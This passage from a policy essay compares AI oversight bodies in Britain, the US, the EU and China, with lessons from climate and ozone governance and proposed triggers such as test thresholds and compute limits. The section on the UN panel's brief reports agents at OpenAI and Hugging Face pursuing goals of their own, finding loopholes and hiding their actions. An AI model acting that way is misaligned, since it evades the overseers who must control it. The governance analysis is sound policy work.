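
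Ministers had to negotiate to keep this access. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government, including at a gathering of developers that the King held in Scotland. By then the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, five that limit what the government can find out and five that limit what it can do.

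| Gaps in what the government can find out | Gaps in what it can do |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain access to models | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds |
| No independent verification of companies' safety claims | Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release |
| No requirement for evidence of safety before release | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
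| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Inadequate rules on liability and redress |

If Parliament filled only the gaps in the first column, Britain would have better assessments but no more power to act on them. Filling only the gaps in the second column would give officials new powers, but they would still depend on companies for much of their evidence.

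There is a case for leaving the institute as it is, because companies may speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The government could keep the institute as a research body and give the legal powers to a separate regulator, which could step in when a company refused access.

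Legal powers would still have limits. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A company that disliked a British demand could choose not to offer its model in Britain, and the government would then lose both access to the model and the chance to test it.

On 19 October, before the committee reported, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would go much further and give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. How far it reaches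 in practice will depend on detailed regulations, which the government plans to write after consulting industry.

Only days earlier, according to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). By convention, governments reply to committee reports within two months, so a full answer on the ten gaps is due by mid-January 2027.

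### Powers in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was set up to work through voluntary agreements with developers, so its formal position is much like the British institute's. In practice it has an advantage, because most of the leading companies are American and some want government contracts. Britain's talks with Washington about early access to models also suggest the US government has some say over who gets that access.

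The EU's AI Office has far stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and require access to the model for testing. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date only from August 2026, so they have little track record. They mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so they may not reach a dangerous model that an American company uses only internally.

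| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
| China's internet regulator | Yes, for many public services | Yes, by refusing to register the service |

China combines compulsory checks with official lists of risks and work by state-backed laboratories. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. These checks are China's strongest power, but they focus on the content a system produces for users, including political content, so they mainly address present harms as the government defines them.

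China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers more distant risks, including AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. It lists countermeasures for these and many other risks, and proposes grading risks by a system's capability and by where and how widely people use it. The framework is guidance rather than law, so it does not require anyone to test for loss of control.

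Some Chinese researchers do test for such dangers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory compared models with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but the tests predate the 2026 rise in cyber ability, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

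In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay probably makes the danger easier for Chinese officials to raise. In a one-party state, that may matter as much as another test result, even though the essay is not a risk assessment and does not require anyone to test anything.

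### Two AI panels and the climate panel

In 2024 a group of UN advisers called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly founded the panel in August 2025, but governments do not approve its findings as they do the IPCC's.

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses authors from among them. Experts review the first draft of a report, and both experts and governments review the second. Finally, government representatives must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers.

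Governments have a smaller role in the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but Bengio and the writers decided the final content.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and no more than two could share a nationality or employer. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A UN secretariat supports the members but does not direct their scientific work.

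| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The IPCC's bureau, from nominations | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Do governments approve the findings? | Yes, line by line in the summary | No, they comment through advisers | No |
| How often does it report? | Full assessments every five to seven years, with special reports between them | Yearly, with occasional updates | Yearly, with briefs between reports |
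| Can it recommend policies? | No | No | No |

Governments can remove useful findings when they approve a panel's report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report, complained in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that governments had cut about three-quarters of a summary section on international cooperation. But a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence about global warming that it has approved.

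Neither AI panel has that advantage. Any government can set aside the findings of the UN panel's July report, because none has formally agreed to them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, nevertheless called the findings "impossible to set aside" in a United Nations release. The United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, also did not agree to the panel's membership.

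The AI panels are much faster than the IPCC. The UN panel first met in person in April 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and published its first report in July. The IPCC's first report took only about two years, so some of the difference may come from the IPCC's age and size. Even a yearly report is slow for AI, because at the doubling times the UN panel cites, the software tasks that leading systems can complete become roughly three to eight times longer each year. This is a good reason to publish short briefs as well.

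The panels also treat agreement differently. The IPCC looks for wording that all its member governments can accept, and uses standard terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must document disagreements as well as consensus, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). This suits a subject that deeply divides experts, but it leaves ministers to judge which side has the better evidence.

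None of the three bodies recommends policies, which helps them work for governments that want different things. The UN panel's reports are also limited to non-military AI, so the panel has little room to study how a military race might lead governments to accept more dangerous systems.

### A fast assessment of one incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face ended. The short interval makes the brief a useful test of fast assessment. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

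The Panel inferred that Bengio's three conditions had occurred together in a real system, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It also found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they are doing. In its view, stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

The Panel neither predicted severe loss of control nor took the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending a policy.

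Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel misread the incident. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, which was to pursue a fixed goal after losing the legitimate ways to reach it. They blame poor security and oversight, and object to language that attributes human motives to agents. They would rather hold companies liable, which does not require accepting a disputed theory about catastrophe.

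They are right that ordinary carelessness explains a good deal. The Panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice and monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. But the minister also said that every affected organisation had met the cybersecurity standards in its jurisdiction. Those standards were evidently too weak for this kind of attacker, whatever its motives.

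Liability would give companies a reason to be more careful, but it works badly for the largest harms, such as a permanent loss of control, for which no court could make a company pay. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the Panel had raised the problem of losses too large for a single company to cover.

The critics' complaint about the choice of case is harder to answer, because by making this incident the subject of its first brief, the Panel helped decide which AI risks governments would discuss. The Panel was careful in refusing to make predictions but less careful in its press release, where it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one incident, even with other research behind it.

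The Panel published the brief unedited and may revise it. A longer review might have improved the wording, but it would not have produced a probability of severe loss of control, because one incident cannot show how often such incidents will happen or how many would end in catastrophe.

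## How can an early warning be made to change a decision?

Governments can do little for decades after a scientific panel issues a warning that proves right. In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to judge how well anyone could predict the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. The White House science office had asked for the study. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was also 3°C. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, calls the 1979 report the first comprehensive assessment of climate change caused by carbon dioxide.

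Charney's group also explained why governments should not wait until they could see the warming. The oceans absorb heat and could delay warming by several decades, by which time a large change might be inevitable. According to the foreword, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Governments mostly waited, and took 18 years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on rich countries' emissions. The United States never ratified it. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from 334 parts per million in 1979 to more than 420.

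Governments acted on the warning about ozone. Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs worldwide, in September 1987.

| | Ozone | Climate |
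|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Fell on a few products, such as aerosols, refrigerators and solvents | Falls on most of the economy, because fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| Substitutes | Cheap ones already existed for aerosols, and chemical companies could develop others | In 1979, low-carbon energy was too expensive or impractical for many uses |
| Industry's position | CFC makers resisted at first, but DuPont, the largest, backed international limits in 1986 | Many fossil fuel companies resisted limits for decades |
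| Visibility of harm | Satellite images showed a "hole", and people understood the link to skin cancer | Warming was slow and hard to tell from ordinary changes in the weather |

Greater scientific certainty does not explain the difference. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, so the danger seemed to be shrinking just before scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Conclusive evidence that CFCs caused the hole came out only after governments had signed the treaty.

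Cost and substitutes probably mattered more, but two cases aren't enough to separate the causes, because all four conditions favoured action on ozone. The conditions also affected one another. DuPont, for example, could support limits more easily because it expected to sell the replacements.

AI has some of the advantages of the ozone case. A few companies build the most capable systems, and their leaders have publicly asked for slower development. But no safer product does the same job, governments want the economic growth from AI, and nothing shows loss of control the way satellite pictures showed the ozone hole. People who warn about AI therefore can't rely on favourable conditions and need institutions that make a warning harder to ignore.

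### Bodies that speak for future people

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. The government sends parliament a report on long-term issues once each term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also chooses subjects of its own, including new technologies, but it rarely handles bills. The committee has survived many changes of government, perhaps because it threatens nobody's power. Its survival shows that other politicians accept it, but it is weak evidence that the committee changes their decisions.

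Israel gave its commissioner for future generations more power. From 2001 the commissioner could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill. A delay at the right moment could have much the same effect as a veto. Some legislators objected to the interference and the cost, and parliament did not fill the post again after the first term ended in 2006.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies, now 55 of them, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for a seven-year term. The commissioner can review a body's work and make recommendations, which the body must take all reasonable steps to follow, according to Minnis (2026) in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*.

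Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, concluded that the law "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Its auditors found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the law little or no explicit consideration. A Welsh Parliament committee reached a similar view in *Fit for the Future* (March 2026). The committee reported complaints about the law's "lack of teeth" and suggested letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

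The committee also found that an accounting problem stopped the commissioner from saving money to pay for reviews. It proposed that parliament, rather than ministers, should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner. This would be an improvement, since a watchdog should not be funded by a government it may need to criticise. The law may have helped more than these complaints suggest, because nobody knows how Welsh public bodies would have behaved without it.

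Two philosophers, John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), propose going further. They suggest four reforms:

- Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and choose their own subjects. The law might also require legislators to read and answer their reports.
- Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a high salary.
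- Posterity impact statements would set out a bill's long-term effects. In a strict version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
- A second chamber of parliament would represent future generations, and no bill could become law without its consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

John and MacAskill think governments could adopt the first three now but call the new chamber speculative. They take the Israeli commissioner, and a similar one in Hungary from 2008 to 2012, as signs that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive an election.

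There is also a democratic objection to the chamber, which is that future people cannot instruct their representatives or dismiss one who misjudges what they would want. In practice, a veto on their behalf would give power to people alive today who hold particular views about the future. Two honest members might disagree about AI, one wanting to slow it down to avoid a permanent catastrophe and the other wanting to speed it up so that later generations inherit better medicine. Voters who lost such an argument might reasonably feel that their government had stopped listening to them.

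Supporters can reply that democracies already protect people who cannot vote, such as children, and let courts overrule majorities. These examples show that majority rule can have limits, but a court applies written law, whereas the new chamber would have to guess what unborn people want. The objection is much weaker against the assemblies and impact statements, because elected legislators would still decide. They could also ignore the advice.

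### A negotiator for the future

Another approach is to change the discussion without giving anyone a veto. Researchers in Japan tested this in a 2014 laboratory study using a game. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first to show that this approach could make choices fairer between generations.

The researchers put 180 students into groups of three. Five groups formed a chain, and each group stood for one generation. A group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money among its members. Option A paid 900 yen more than option B, but reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. The table shows the payments to the first four groups if every group made the same choice.

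| Group | Everyone chooses A | Everyone chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Second | 2,700 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Third | 1,800 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Fourth | 900 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Total | 9,000 yen | 10,800 yen |

In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person still took a share of their own group's money, so they had no financial reason to argue for B.

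Of the 35 groups with a representative, 21 (60%) chose B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28%) without one. About 54% of the other members in groups with a representative also ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of people in the groups without one. The effect was clearest in groups where at least one member did not already tend to share with others. Where all three members did, about half the groups chose B with or without a representative.

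The effect is large, but the evidence is limited. The 60 decisions came from only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups had chosen, so one generous group may have influenced the next. The participants were Japanese students following instructions from professors, and may have tried to do what the researchers seemed to want. The representative was one of three people in the room, and might have less influence in a cabinet of 20.

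The game also left out much of what makes long-horizon risks difficult, because every group knew exactly how much option A would cost the next one. A minister who wants to protect people in 2060 may still not know which AI policy would do so.

Studies outside the laboratory have had mixed results. In 2021, Kuo and colleagues ran an online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses, and asked a random half of the participants to imagine life as future people. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme by 11%, but supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in Bangladesh in which the method worked in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study in which it did not increase donations to environmental groups.

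In 2022, 15 employees of the water bureau in the Japanese city of Suita discussed the water supply in 2050, first as themselves and later as residents of that year. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that they proposed different measures as future residents. But they had studied the city's past decisions before the later discussions, and there was no separate control group, so the study can't separate the effect of imagining the future from that of extra time and practice.

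The town of Yahaba has gone furthest. In 2015, some residents drew up plans as present-day citizens and others as future ones, and then the groups negotiated. Hara reports in *Application of Future Design to Policies* that the final proposal kept more than half of the measures from the "future" groups. The town opened an office to continue the work in 2019, and 20 officials used the method in 2023 to review its urban development plan.

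Yahaba shows that a local government can adopt the method, though Hara is one of the researchers developing it and has a stake in its success. A stronger test would compare what the town later built and paid for with the choices of similar towns. National governments could run a cheap trial by assigning one official in some AI policy meetings to speak for people living in 2060, then comparing the decisions with those from other meetings.

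### Review dates and duties to respond

Neither a commissioner nor a role-playing exercise obliges a minister to act when new evidence arrives, but a law can. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) includes such adaptable rules among its five elements:

1. Guiding values, which governments build into a technology's development from the start.
2. Strategic intelligence, which includes foresight and technology assessment.
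3. Engagement with the public and other affected groups.
4. Agile regulation, which officials can adjust as a technology changes.
5. International cooperation on science and standards.

The framework is a useful checklist. Britain, for example, has a good deal of strategic intelligence about AI but very little regulation of frontier models. However, the framework is general guidance for many technologies. It does not set a date or a level of danger at which a government must act, so a government could work on all five elements for years and still put off every difficult decision.

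The Montreal Protocol had a more definite mechanism for revising decisions. In 1987 governments promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But they also agreed to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and could tighten existing limits without requiring every country to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Countries could therefore accept a modest agreement before the science was settled, knowing they could strengthen it later.

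A review can also weaken a rule, as the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act shows. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends reviewing AI controls at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months. Such frequent reviews would suit the speed of the technology, but they take up scarce technical staff and give lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. A sensible compromise would be to review technical thresholds often and basic duties rarely, and to require published evidence for any change, whether it tightens or loosens a rule.

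Governments can also bind themselves to answer advice. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to reply each year to a progress report from an independent committee. Ministers can still reply without saying anything of substance, so they should also have to name the official responsible and a deadline for each recommendation they accept, and give a reason that outsiders can check for each one they reject.

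Foresight teams need a way to tell whether anyone acts on their work. James Ancell, who used to run the British Cabinet Office's team, describes a simple one in an interview by Hashemi (2026), in *How to get government to think long-term*. The team gave each product a grade:

- D if nobody read it.
- C if many people read or liked it.
- B if it influenced people and they discussed it.
- A if it led to some action, such as a meeting or a further investigation.

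The grades are a better measure than download counts, but an A is too easy to get. At one kind of event, the team asked an audience of about 900 to type what they would do next, and counted these stated intentions as an A. A stricter scale would reserve the top grade for a changed budget, rule or plan, with a check a year later on whether the change had lasted.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

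An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set action when a measurement crosses a threshold. Xavier recommends such triggers where uncertainty is high, so that crossing the threshold automatically leads to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Many AI companies' safety plans already contain something similar, though a company can usually rewrite its own plan.

The example below shows how a compulsory version might work for cyberattacks. The rule and its numbers are invented, but the test resembles Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network.

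1. Officials name the danger, which is that users without much skill could employ a model to break into well-defended companies.
2. Before release, a public institute lets the model attack the simulated network ten times with its safeguards off.
3. The trigger is three or more successful attacks.
4. If the model crosses it, the developer must delay the release until outside testers have spent two weeks trying, and failing, to get past the safeguards. It must also keep the model's weights private, so that users cannot remove the safeguards.
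5. A regulator receives the results at the same time as the developer, and can block a release that breaks the rule.
6. The delay ends when the safeguards pass. Officials review the test and the threshold every six months.

The trigger is lower than the level that worries officials because a test of only ten attacks can understate a model's ability. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it succeeds half the time. By chance, such a model would miss a trigger of five successes in about 38% of tests, but a trigger of three in only about 5%. The lower trigger also produces more false alarms, since a model that succeeds only 20% of the time would set it off in about a third of tests.

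On the institute's real test, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed run, so this trigger would have given no early warning. A developer that started work on safeguards only after crossing it might have had to hold back a finished product for months. The rule therefore needs an earlier trigger that obliges developers to start preparing. This trigger could use an easier test, such as the small network that a model first defeated in April 2026.

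People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree in advance on what to do if a test shows it, especially before they know whose product will be affected. A minister who had announced such a commitment would also find it harder to make an exception for a favoured company.

But someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and people can dispute the answer, as METR's doubts about one of Anthropic's own thresholds showed. Loss of control is even harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it. For that danger, a government could hold back models above a certain level of ability unless the developer shows good evidence that people can control them. Nobody yet knows exactly what that evidence should be, so such a rule could stop development for a long time, and its supporters should say so openly.

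### When a compute threshold goes out of date

Lawmakers have often used a simpler trigger, the amount of computing that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then meet extra safety duties. For many language models, a rough formula gives the total:

training calculations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the model × pieces of text it is trained on

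Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, calculations, which is just below the European threshold.

The formula is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year. Three years after the law was written, a developer could match a model that was exactly at the original threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ calculations. The presumption would not apply to the new model, even though it was just as capable.

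Models can also improve after their main training run. Xavier points to large recent gains in mathematics, software and scientific reasoning from further training and from letting a model do more computing while it answers a question. The computing used to answer questions does not count towards a limit on training, however much it improves the answers.

Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would also catch many older or less efficient models that pose little danger. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. These powers will help only if officials have recent test results and act on them quickly.

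Developers can estimate how much computing power a model will require before training begins, when there is no model to test. Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for measuring how dangerous they are. Governments could require developers to notify a regulator of any planned training run above a set threshold and to provide access to the model for testing. The test results would then determine which safeguards apply. Smaller models would need another trigger for testing, such as scores on public benchmarks close to those of models already covered.
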